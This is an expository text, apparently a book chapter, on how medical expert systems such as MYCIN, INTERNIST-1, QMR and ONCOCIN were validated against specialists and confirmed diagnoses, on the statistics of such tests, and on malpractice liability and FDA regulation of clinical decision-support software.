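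Letsinger then turned to the evaluators' own recommendations. Many of the ten prescriptions for a patient were the same or nearly the same, and combining these left an average of 4.2 different treatments per patient. An evaluator's own recommendation usually matched one of these treatments, so the other seven evaluators had in effect already rated it. This let him score 71 of the 80 recommendations.

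The evaluators averaged 69.9%, against 58.5% for the original prescribers in the same analysis, and half of the evaluators scored higher than the best prescriber. Of the results in the three studies, the evaluators' average comes closest to measuring how high a specialist can score when judged by other specialists. It suggests that a program as good as the evaluators would score about 70%. MYCIN scored 65% in the published table, somewhat below the average evaluator.

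The evaluators may have had an advantage over the Stanford physicians, who had no list of prescriptions to consult. The forms asked the evaluators to write their own recommendation before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nobody could enforce this, and a specialist who looked ahead might have seen a good treatment he had not thought of. The analysis also left out the nine recommendations that matched no prescription, some of which the other evaluators might have rejected. The 70% is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount.

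### What the simpler design left out

In Study 1, evaluators had judged each step of the consultation, from the need for treatment to the choice of drugs. In Study 3, evaluators scored only the final prescription, which made the forms quick to complete and let the researchers hide MYCIN's prescriptions among the physicians'. The evaluators never saw the program's reasoning, so they could not tell whether it had recommended a good drug for a bad reason.

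This was a loss, because the choice of drug is an insensitive test of a diagnosis. Clancey and Cooper's rounding test showed that MYCIN's list of suspected organisms could change while its therapy stayed the same. A program with many errors in its diagnostic rules could still pass a test like Study 3, as long as one drug covered all the possibilities for each patient.

Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, argued that evaluators should examine a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer. He also wanted them to measure the structure of its reasoning, partly to estimate whether the approach would still work in a larger field. A score on ten cases of one disease does not help answer that question. MYCIN's group knew that reasoning might matter, and *The Problem of Evaluation* lists it among the things worth evaluating,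 along with the program's dialogue with users, equipment, efficiency and cost. Evaluating each of these would have taken more of the evaluators' time, and some of them had already needed a year in Study 2.

### Nine stages of development and evaluation

The group drew on this experience to describe how evaluation should proceed over the life of an expert system. Their scheme, which developed one that Shortliffe and Davis had published in 1975, has nine steps:

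1. Design the system and state its long-range goals, including how the builders will measure success.
2. Build a prototype to show that the approach is feasible.
3. Run informal test cases, and use the reactions of experts and users to refine the system.
4. Evaluate the quality of its decisions formally.
5. Evaluate formally whether its intended users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in one trial setting.
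7. Study whether it is useful on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that people can use it widely.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance.

Many systems never got past Step 3, in which the builders keep asking how the program did on the latest case. The three MYCIN studies belong to Step 4, as does an evaluation of PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program. The chapter names these two systems as the main examples of those that had reached Step 4. A system that does badly in Step 4 returns to Step 3. The group recommended regression testing after each revision.

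Step 1 is the easiest to neglect, and MYCIN shows how hard it is to do well. The group had felt that a majority of experts should approve of the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it in a clinic. MYCIN never reached this target. After Study 3, in which no physician won majority approval in more than seven of ten cases, the group decided that the target might have been unrealistic. A standard that no actual specialist can meet is a good example of what Chandrasekaran called the "superhuman human" fallacy. Lowering the target was therefore reasonable, but it left the group without a clear figure for acceptable performance. They could show that MYCIN did about as well as Stanford's faculty on ten patients. Whether it was safe enough for general use would also depend on how often its errors were serious, and an average rating does not distinguish a prescription that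 an evaluator mildly disliked from a potentially fatal one.

The steps are ordered to rule out explanations for failure one at a time. If a system does well in Step 4 but users reject it in Step 5, its builders can attribute the rejection to something other than its decisions, such as the dialogue or the terminal. That inference is sound only if the Step 4 result holds for the patients and information that users bring to the program. MYCIN's result came from ten patients at one hospital, described in summaries that someone else had prepared, so a physician who rejected the program in a clinic might still have had good reason to doubt its advice. When the group wrote, hardly any expert system had been formally tested in Step 5.

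## Testing programs against confirmed diagnoses and in working clinics

An operation or autopsy can sometimes establish what disease a patient had, whatever specialists thought beforehand. MYCIN's builders had no such standard, but when a program's whole task is diagnosis, the obvious test is to compare its answer with the confirmed disease. INTERNIST-1, a program for general internal medicine, was tested this way in 1982.

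### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. It was meant to handle patients with several diseases at once and to cover all of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection. After 15 person-years of work, its knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

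The program stores its knowledge in disease profiles rather than IF-THEN rules. Each profile lists the findings that can occur in a disease, with two numbers for each. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, a history of chronic alcoholism has an evoking strength of 2 and a frequency of 4. The program converts these numbers to points, so such a history adds 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis and its known absence subtracts 15. The disease also loses points for each of the patient's findings that it cannot explain, up to 40 for a finding that physicians must always account for.

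The program takes the disease with the highest score and looks for its competitors. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them explains alone. The program accepts the leading disease if it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, a little more than the 80 points it gives for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Otherwise it asks more questions, and if it runs out of useful ones, it lists the candidates without choosing. After accepting a disease, it sets aside every finding the disease could explain and starts again on the rest. This lets it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it also causes the program's most common error.

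### Nineteen published cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly printed difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital. An invited physician, the discussant, received the patient's findings and argued for a diagnosis, and then a pathologist revealed the correct one. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982) describes a test in which Miller, Pople and Myers gave the program the findings that the discussants had received. They used cases from 1969 because they had not tried any of that year's cases during development, and they left the knowledge base unchanged throughout the test.

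They first read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. These patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. They counted an answer as correct if the pathologists had confirmed it or if everyone agreed that the patient had the syndrome. A correct answer could be definitive, or it could be tentative if it stood at the top of an unresolved list.

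| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the clinicians who had treated the patients found 28, and the discussants found 35. The discussants did better than the program mainly because they made more definitive diagnoses, 40 compared with its 22. The share of definitive diagnoses that were correct was similar, at 77% for the program, 74% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants. The clinicians, the discussants or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed.

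The selection of cases favoured the program because it excluded patients whose diseases were missing from the knowledge base. A physician cannot check in advance whether a patient's diseases are covered. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program found 58% of the diagnoses it covered, as it did here, it would find only about 41–44% of those in an unselected series. It might also make more wrong diagnoses, because when the true disease is missing, another disease may beat its remaining competitors by 90 points. Miller and colleagues reasonably excluded these cases to test the program's reasoning and not its coverage, but a hospital would need to know about both.

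The most frequent cause of error, occurring six times, was crediting a finding to the wrong disease. In one case the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium helps to bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the deficiency. The disease profile listed predisposing factors and consequences together, and the program could not distinguish them. In another case it diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis, because it had no knowledge of anatomy and so could not work out which organ was pressing on the stomach. It also counted related findings twice. When conjugated bilirubin is raised in the blood, it usually appears in the urine as well, and each finding added points to the same diseases.

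These errors are more useful to a builder than the total score because each one points to something to repair. A comparison with specialists' prescriptions, like the third MYCIN study, could not have revealed them. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use and called for a trial on new patients that would compare it with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

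### Four commercial programs

By the early 1990s physicians could buy diagnostic programs, although few people had evaluated them. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a program developed from INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case in the vocabulary that each program's developer provided, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also made their own lists.

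The share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs, and no program did best on every measure. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses were relevant, so a physician would have to disregard most of each list. The programs also suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had listed as reasonable. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and later judged relevant.

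This last result is the best argument for using such a program, since a physician may need a reminder of possible diagnoses more than a final one. But Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the others. The journal's editorial, Kassirer's *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), gave the programs a grade of C. Umscheid and Hanson's *A Follow-Up Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2011) raised it to C+.

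The 52–71% is not comparable with INTERNIST-1's 58%, because INTERNIST-1 had to put the right disease first, on cases its builders had screened, while the later programs could offer a list. Scores vary widely even for a single program. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a later review that pooled the published tests, gives Iliad a 62% rate of retrieving the correct diagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 86%. Nearly all the variation between Iliad's studies (99%) was beyond what chance would produce. The studies must have differed in their cases, users or scoring, so a buyer cannot rely on a single accuracy figure for a program.

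### Choosing the cases

Builders of expert systems in other fields met the same difficulty. O'Keefe, Balci and Smith argued in 1987 that "the issue is the coverage of the test data", meaning how well the test cases represent the problems the system will handle. Fifty varied cases may test more parts of a rule base than a thousand routine ones.

O'Keefe and O'Leary illustrate the choice of test cases with a system that predicts bankruptcy. Between 2% and 5% of American firms fail in a year. On a sample in which 4% fail, a system that predicts that every firm will survive is 96% accurate but identifies none of the failures. The tester should therefore include far more failing firms than a random sample would contain.

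A test enriched with failing firms measures how well a system tells failing firms from sound ones, but it can greatly exaggerate how far a user can trust a warning. Suppose a system detects 90% of failing firms and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In a test with 100 firms of each kind, it raises 100 alarms, of which 90 are correct. Among 1,000 ordinary firms, of which 40 will fail, it raises 36 correct alarms and 96 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. Published puzzles and collections of difficult cases raise the same problem in medicine.

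Past outcomes can also mislead. If a bank's expert predicted a year ago that a company would do badly and the bank then withdrew its support, the prediction may have caused the company's present trouble. The outcome would appear to confirm the expert's judgment, and a system that agreed with him would get credit for it.

Experts also make mistakes. Either O'Keefe or O'Leary helped develop a system for selecting personnel and found during its validation that the human expert had missed or misread something in several test cases. A tester who counted every disagreement with the expert as an error would have marked some of the system's correct answers wrong.

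### Measuring agreement

If two judges sort cases into a few categories, they will sometimes agree by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. O'Keefe and O'Leary work through 20 cases that a system and an expert each classify as A, B or C. The two agree on 13 cases, or 65%. But both put 65% of the cases in category A, so they would agree on about 49% by chance, and kappa is only .32. With 20 cases, this is not significantly different from chance. The same calculation gives a kappa of roughly .18 for the specialists who judged the third MYCIN study, who agreed 59.1% of the time when chance would give about 50%.

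For results on a numerical scale, O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend taking the difference between the system's score and the expert's on each case, then calculating a confidence interval for the average difference. If the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant. Testing each output separately may mislead when the outputs depend on one another. For example, two drugs may each be acceptable alone but harmful in combination.

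The formal version of this procedure starts from the hypothesis that the system is valid and rejects that hypothesis only if the evidence is strong enough. Hilden and Habbema objected in 1990 that the developer should have to prove the system good, rather than others having to prove it bad. The objection is serious because a weak test makes the system more likely to pass under the original procedure.

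Suppose judges score a program an average of half a point below a specialist on a ten-point scale, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. With 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from −0.9 to 1.9. The program passes because the interval includes zero. With 100 cases the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the same program fails. A better procedure is to decide first how large a shortfall would be tolerable, say one point, and accept the program only if the whole interval lies below that limit. The program then passes with 100 cases and fails with 10, because ten cases cannot rule out a shortfall of nearly two points.

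### Two ways to be wrong about a system

In 1981, Balci and Sargent named the risks of the two errors a tester can make. The builder's risk is the probability of rejecting a sound system, which leads to wasted development work and may end the project. The user's risk is the probability of accepting an unsound system, which exposes people to its bad advice. A stricter pass mark lowers the user's risk but raises the builder's. The tester needs more or better evidence to lower both.

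The acceptable level of each risk depends on what the system replaces. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought a high user's risk acceptable for XCON because the people who had configured Digital's computers before it had performed rather poorly. For medical systems they wanted a user's risk of virtually zero, which they said is very difficult to show. The difficulty follows from simple probability. If a program makes no serious error in ten cases, its true rate of serious error could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases in a row without a serious error.

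Some mistakes also matter more than others. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest that if a system sorts cases into A, B and C, the tester might tolerate mistaking A for B but not A for C. A physician would reason the same way about meningitis, because treating a viral case as bacterial gives the patient unnecessary antibiotics, while treating a bacterial case as viral can be fatal.

### The physician and the program together

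All these methods score the program's output, but the physician decides the patient's care after seeing it. In 1996 Miller proposed judging a system by "whether the user plus the system is better than the unaided user" at a specified task. Berner, who quotes Miller in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2003), observed that researchers had since studied the question several times and still disagreed about how to measure the answer.

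One way to test whether a system influences its users is to record their judgments before and after they see its answer. In the first test of EDP-XPERT, a system that judged the controls in computerized accounting systems, auditors who were junior specialists gave their own ratings, saw the system's, and could then revise theirs. A significant number did, which shows that the system influenced them. To find out whether it improved their judgment, the researchers would also need to know which ratings were correct.

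Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, had 108 physicians, most of them internists or family physicians, use QMR on written cases. They sorted the cases by difficulty and by the quality of the information QMR could supply. The physicians did significantly better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could supply better information. The benefit of a program therefore depends on the mix of cases in a practice. Because this comparison is between kinds of case, it does not show how much better the physicians did with QMR than they would have done without it.

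Users also affect what the program receives. The findings in a written case, such as the summaries in the third MYCIN study, have already been chosen, but in a clinic the physician must choose them. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, which compared a diagnostic expert system with two language models on 36 cases, three physicians marked the findings they thought relevant to each diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three chose the same finding only 20% of the time, and half of the findings were chosen by just one physician. When the physicians recorded every clinical finding instead, all three identified 91% of them. A program's performance may therefore depend on which physician selects the findings.

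### Programs in working clinics

A field test, in which the builders install the system and let users report its errors, is the cheapest way to learn about real use. O'Keefe and O'Leary restrict field tests to systems with a very low user's risk whose users can recognize a mistake. A mechanic knows a program's advice was wrong if the machine still does not work after following it, but a physician often cannot tell, because a patient's recovery is a poor guide to whether the treatment was right.

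ONCOCIN's builders intended it for routine use in a clinic from the start. Shortliffe and colleagues describe a system that busy oncologists would use themselves after examining each patient. The oncologists could approve its recommendation or change it, and the system recorded every change. From these records, evaluators can see when a physician treating a patient disagreed with the program, which they could not learn from MYCIN's written cases. A change may mean that the program was wrong, that the physician had misremembered the protocol, or that the protocol did not cover the case.

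ONCOCIN needed a formal test before physicians relied on its advice, and Hickam and colleagues published one in 1985. According to O'Keefe and O'Leary, it was a blinded comparison like MYCIN's and used weighted kappa, which treats some disagreements as worse than others. ONCOCIN performed reasonably close to the experts at Stanford, where it had been developed. But agreement with oncologists is an awkward measure for this program. One of its purposes was to correct the departures from protocol that physicians made when working from memory, so a program that did this perfectly would sometimes disagree with them.

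Evaluators can measure a program's effect on record-keeping without relying on expert opinion. To analyse a protocol's results, researchers need the data it requires, and Shortliffe and colleagues report that clinics did not always collect these data completely and accurately. Anyone can count the required items in records made with and without the program. A complete record may still be inaccurate, though, because a physician who must fill in a field may enter a guess.

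The most important trials in clinics tested a statistical program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. De Dombal's group in Leeds published their work on it in 1972. The program used Bayes' rule to find the most probable diagnosis from how often each symptom had occurred among past patients with each disease. In an invented example, a quarter of patients have appendicitis, and 70% of them have pain low on the right side, compared with 20% of other patients. A new patient with that pain then has a probability of appendicitis of .175 / (.175 + .15), or about 54%. Unlike an expert system in the sense used here, the program did not require specialists to state any rules.

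The program belongs in the comparison because a test against confirmed diagnoses does not depend on how a program reasons. Abdominal pain also suits such a test, since surgery often reveals the cause within days. Adams and colleagues later extended the evaluation to several hospitals and published a multi-centre study in 1986.

The organizers of such a trial must consider what caused any improvement. A statistical program needs the same facts about every patient, so doctors must fill in a structured form. The form alone may help them by reminding them to ask questions they would have skipped. Telling doctors how often their diagnoses proved correct may also improve their judgment without any computer. If a hospital introduces the form, the feedback and the program together and compares its results with the previous year's, it can attribute any improvement only to the three combined.

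To separate the effects, the organizers would need to compare doctors who work as before with three other groups: one given the form, one given the form and feedback, and one given the form, feedback and the program. They should assign whole hospitals or teams to these groups, because a doctor who has learned from the form will ask better questions of every patient. A hospital that could get most of the benefit from the form alone would have little reason to buy the program.

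O'Keefe and O'Leary also caution that the groups in a controlled trial may differ in skill before it begins, and that a few cases may not reveal the difference. They add that users may need time before the program helps them, so a short trial can understate its value.

### How far each system got

The commercial programs were on sale before Berner and colleagues compared them, which was the reverse of the order MYCIN's builders had recommended. The table gives the main evidence for each system.

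| System | Test of its answers | Evidence about people using it |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Specialists' ratings, blinded in the third study | No formal trial in a clinic |
| INTERNIST-1 | 43 major diagnoses in 19 published cases | None; still a research tool in 1982 |
| Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR | 105 difficult cases based on real patients | For QMR, 108 physicians working on written cases |
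| EDP-XPERT | Comparison with auditors | Auditors' ratings before and after seeing its output |
| ONCOCIN | Blinded comparison at Stanford | Designed for direct use by oncologists in a clinic |
| Leeds program (statistical) | Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain | Multi-centre study in 1986 |

Most systems were tested less thoroughly than any of these. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986) describes expert system validation as "ad-hoc, informal, and in some cases of dubious value", with a few exceptions. One reason was money. O'Leary's survey of developers found that validation generally received a much smaller share of the budget than they had planned, and O'Keefe and O'Leary note that project teams often considered further development more important.

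## Deciding who answers for harm

Any program that physicians use for long enough will give some of them wrong advice, and testing can only make this rarer. Suppose a physician asks a program what daily dose of digitalis to give a patient with poor kidney function. The right dose is 0.125 milligrams, because the patient's kidneys will remove the drug slowly, but the program recommends 0.25. The physician prescribes that dose, the drug accumulates, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm. The patient could sue the physician, the hospital, the company that sold the program, or the specialist whose knowledge went into it.

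Lawyers took up the question of who is liable for harm caused by a computer program before any court did. Brannigan and Dayhoff wrote in *Liability for Personal Injuries Caused by Defective Medical Computer Programs* (1981) that no court had yet considered such an injury but that a case was inevitable. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel asked in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985) what legal status a program has when it gives medical advice, and how physicians and regulators could determine whether it was safe. They found few if any definitive answers. Cole predicted in *Expert System Liability* (1987), a post to an online forum on artificial intelligence, that a patient's lawyer would name everyone involved as a defendant, because the law did not make clear who was liable.

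### Negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the appropriate standard, and injured him as a result. Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, applied this test to expert systems in detail. A physician must show the skill, knowledge and care that members of her profession ordinarily show in similar circumstances. Relying on a program does not in itself breach that standard. Brannigan and Dayhoff compared medical programs with navigational charts, whose users may trust the data but must still apply professional judgment. A physician can reasonably rely on a program to flag the test results it was designed to flag, but she must notice for herself when a patient has a susceptibility that the program does not check. The claim against the digitalis physician would probably depend on whether ordinary physicians would have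 considered the kidneys.

A physician could also be negligent in choosing a program. Mortimer suggested that a jury might fault someone who bought a new system without finding out how the medical community had received it.

Negligence by the company would be harder to prove. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind do not normally happen when people take care. Mortimer thought this inference probably would not help a patient, since programs contain errors even when programmers are careful. The patient might need an expert witness to find the mistake in the code and explain what the programmer should have done differently. The company's records of verification and validation could be evidence for either side. The company could show that it had run an anomaly checker and many test cases, or the patient could show that a simple check would have revealed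 the missing rule.

The 1990 article *Expert Systems* says that the specialists who supply knowledge, the engineers who encode it and the users could all be sued. But to win against a specialist, a patient given a wrong dose would have to show that the error came from the specialist and not from an engineer's misunderstanding, and that a competent specialist would not have given the same advice. Disagreements among the judges in the third MYCIN study suggest that the second point could be hard to prove in a disputed area of medicine.

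### Strict liability and the question of whether advice is a product

Under strict product liability, as set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company took every possible precaution. Good test records would therefore not excuse the seller of the digitalis program, although testing might prevent injuries. The usual justification is that the seller profits from the product, knows more about its risks than the buyers, and can spread the cost of injuries through the price.

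The rule covers products and not services, so writers argued about whether an advisory program was a product or a service. Brannigan and Dayhoff concluded that courts would treat medical programs as products. Others replied that an expert system is more like a service because, in effect, it practises medicine. Mortimer listed considerations on both sides. A program comes on a disk that somebody can own, and its maker can correct it after the sale, as with a machine. However, its value lies in the ideas it contains, and the patient neither owns nor operates it.

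She found a more useful test in how the program reaches its user, and borrowed a comparison with suits to explain it. She would treat a program that a company sells unchanged to many buyers as a product, like a ready-made suit. A program written for a single hospital is more like a tailored suit. Its developer cannot spread the cost of an injury over many sales, so she would treat the work as a service and apply negligence.

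Even if the program is a product, the physician who uses it is providing a service. Courts had already faced this combination with ordinary instruments. In *Magrine v. Krasnica*, a 1967 New Jersey case, a hypodermic needle broke in a dental patient's jaw. The court declined to hold the dentist strictly liable, because he was no better able than the patient to discover the defect, and concluded that the manufacturer should be liable. By the same reasoning, the digitalis patient could bring a strict liability claim against the seller but only a negligence claim against the physician. The position of hospitals was less certain, and Brannigan and Dayhoff warned that a hospital that wrote or distributed a program might count as its manufacturer.

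Liability also depends on the kind of defect. Suppose the designers meant the program to halve the dose for patients with poor kidney function, but somebody typed 1.0 instead of 0.5. The program then departs from its design, which is a manufacturing defect, the kind to which strict liability most clearly applies. If the designers had never considered kidney function, the defect would be in the design. The patient would then have to show that a better design had been reasonably available, which is close to proving negligence.

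Brannigan and Dayhoff observed that the two kinds of defect are hard to separate in software. Separating them is especially hard in a rule base, where the same wrong number could come from a specialist's opinion, an engineer's misunderstanding or a typing mistake. A record of why somebody wrote each rule, like the reasons TEIRESIAS stored, could help a court tell them apart.

Information can be defective even when every fact in it is correct. In a 1981 case that Brannigan and Dayhoff discuss, a federal appeals court found a Jeppesen chart for pilots unsafe for its purpose because its graphic presentation was misleading, although its information was accurate. The case is a close precedent for medical advice, since a chart also gives information to a professional who decides what to do. On this reasoning, a correct program could be defective if its output confused physicians. The old Digitalis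 Advisor, with its obscure "factor of reduction", might have been open to such a claim.

Mortimer recommended a compromise in which companies that mass-produced systems would be strictly liable for manufacturing defects, while negligence would govern design defects, custom-made systems and physicians. She took seriously the objection that strict liability would hold a developer to a higher standard than the physicians whose work the program imitated. She also thought strict liability might drive out small companies that could not afford insurance. *Liability for medical expert systems* raises the possibility that legislators would restrict lawsuits to avoid discouraging developers.

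The compromise would help patients least with the errors most typical of expert systems. A missing rule or a poor medical judgment is usually a design fault, so the patient would again have to prove something close to negligence.

### The physician as intermediary

The seller's natural defence is that a physician decided what to do with the advice, since an advisory program can harm a patient only if somebody acts on its recommendation. With some other medical software, nobody has the chance to make that decision. By the late 1980s, an error in a computerized radiation machine had given patients incorrect doses, killing two people and seriously injuring several others.

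American drug law already had a rule for a similar situation. A manufacturer must usually warn the people who use a dangerous product, but under the learned intermediary rule, as *Medical Implant Litigation and Failure to Warn* describes it, the manufacturer of a prescription drug need only warn the prescribing physician. According to the law firm Reed Smith (1998), the phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, and the American Law Institute endorsed the rule in its 1997 draft of a new *Restatement*. According to Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), the rule is based on the premises that physicians have the knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, deal directly with the patient, and are best placed to give personal advice.

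The rule concerns warnings, so it does not directly cover a program that recommends the wrong dose. Writers on expert systems extended the reasoning: if a physician can judge the advice, she is responsible for following it. Mortimer thought that the physician's judgment arguably broke the chain of causation between the program and the injury. COMET, a program published by the British Medical Association to advise on consent to treatment, relied on the same idea. Users read on its opening screen that they were ultimately responsible for their decisions, and each session ended with a warning that they might well disagree with the program's reasoning.

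This argument depends on whether the physician can judge the advice. *Limitations of Comment k* reports that courts have been reluctant to extend the rule from drugs to medical devices, because they expect physicians to understand pharmacology but not engineering. The digitalis program involves both. If it prints only "0.25", the physician can compare the dose with what she knows about the drug, but she cannot tell whether the program took kidney function into account. If it displays the rules it used, she can see that none mentions kidney function, and she needs only medical knowledge to recognize the omission.

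Explanation therefore became a legal matter as well as a technical one. If a system explains its advice clearly, its seller can more easily argue that the physician could have caught the error, and a physician who read the explanation and accepted the advice has a weaker excuse.

The seller benefits from giving the physician an explanation, and a reconstructive explanation that hides the program's mistake might serve the seller as well as a faithful one. Physicians also miss errors they could in principle detect, as Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists sometimes did even when shown step-by-step reasoning. If courts assume that a physician who can check the advice will catch its errors, they will hold her responsible for many errors she was likely to miss.

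### A case that reached the courts

Court decisions about advisory software are rare. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) describes one from New Jersey, *Skounakis v. Sotillo*. A physician prescribed phendimetrazine and liothyronine together for weight loss, and the patient died of a blocked coronary artery. Her husband sued the physician and Dr. G's Franchising Companies, which had supplied the physician with software that allegedly endorsed the combination.

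The husband's expert witness, a cardiologist, testified that the software should not have included the combination because its dangers were well known. The trial court held that he was not qualified to give this opinion because he was not a software expert, and ruled for both defendants without a trial. In March 2018 the appeals court reversed. It held that the question was whether the drugs suited the patient, which a physician could answer without knowing how the software worked.

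This is much easier for a patient than finding the mistake inside the program, as Mortimer had expected patients would have to do. But the ruling only allowed the suit to continue and did not decide whether either defendant was liable. Weiss points out that the ruling left open how accurate such a program has to be, and how a patient can prove that the supplier caused an injury when only a physician could prescribe the drugs. It also did not settle whether the learned intermediary rule could protect a supplier that told physicians to read the drugs' labels. The label for liothyronine warned against such combinations.

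### Liability for not consulting a program

Lawyers also considered whether a physician could be liable for not using an expert system. Suppose the program would have recommended the right dose of digitalis, but the physician never consulted it and prescribed 0.25 milligrams from memory. The patient might argue that a careful physician would have used the program.

Bigelow (1977) noted that writers had proposed a duty to use computers in high-risk situations, though no case had explicitly recognized one. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, thought courts might require physicians to consult diagnostic computers once these were ready for clinical use. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, went further, arguing that a physician might be liable for not using a technology that few others had adopted, if it was accessible to her and reduced the risk to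 patients.

Few expert systems of the time could have met that last condition. The patient must show that physicians who use the program harm fewer people than physicians who do not, and evidence that it gives good advice is not enough. MYCIN never had a trial that compared the two groups. Mortimer's strongest example of a duty to use a computer system was a network that matched donated organs with patients. Federal law required transplant hospitals to join the network if they wanted Medicare and Medicaid payments, so she thought a physician who failed to use it would be liable.

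A physician who rejects a program's advice takes another risk. ONCOCIN recorded every change an oncologist made to its recommendations. If the patient was later harmed, his lawyer could use the record to show that the physician had seen the better dose and overruled it. If the physician had also recorded a good reason for the change, she could use the same entry in her defence.

Physicians seemed less worried than the lawyers. In the 1981 survey by Teach and Shortliffe, they rated 17 possible effects of consultation systems on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant the effect was likely. They expected patients to blame the program for errors in their care (−.23), one of only three effects they considered likely. They thought serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice, were unlikely (+.32).

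Both averages were close to zero, with standard deviations above 1, so many physicians held the opposite view. Twenty-nine non-physicians who answered the same questions also expected patients to blame the program (−.30), but were almost evenly divided about legal problems (−.04). The physicians may have assumed that a patient who blamed the program would not blame them, but Cole predicted that a lawyer would sue everybody.

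### The FDA and independent review

A regulator can require evidence of safety before anyone is harmed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this role for medical devices, which it approves and monitors. The agency drafted guidance on computer products in September 1987. According to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), in 1989 it issued a general statement on how it would decide whether a program was a medical device and, if so, how to regulate it. The agency later dropped this draft policy. The trade press article *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, published by Scrip, reports that regulators had decided a single policy was impractical for software that was growing more complex so quickly.

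Congress drew a line in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

- It does not process medical images or signals.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
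- Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose is to let the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the program.

The third condition excludes advice given directly to patients. Mortimer had treated home-use programs separately for a similar reason, since no physician stands between the program and the person it advises. The fourth makes the reasoning behind the learned intermediary argument a condition for avoiding regulation. It concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a program could meet it even if busy clinicians seldom reviewed anything.

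The FDA issued its latest interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid enforcement. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will now not take enforcement action against some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. Under the new guidance, the agency also accepts some risk scores, such as one that estimates a patient's chance of a cardiovascular event. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They also say that the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as promoting innovation in artificial intelligence, although the document never mentions artificial intelligence by name.

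Under this guidance, software still counts as a device if clinicians must act on its advice quickly, for example within 24 hours, if it lacks verification and validation, or if its advice does not come from well-understood and accepted sources. MYCIN would probably be a device, because it advised on patients who could not wait a day or two for laboratory results, and many of its rules recorded the judgments of individual specialists. ONCOCIN might have a better claim to exemption, since much of its knowledge came from written protocols and the clinic visits it supported were less urgent.

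The FDA's concern about urgent advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. Cooley objects that physicians constantly make urgent decisions, and that the agency supports its concern only with a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but in newer experiments clinicians did accept wrong advice from AI systems. Those experiments did not test whether time pressure makes the problem worse, which is the claim the FDA's rule depends on.

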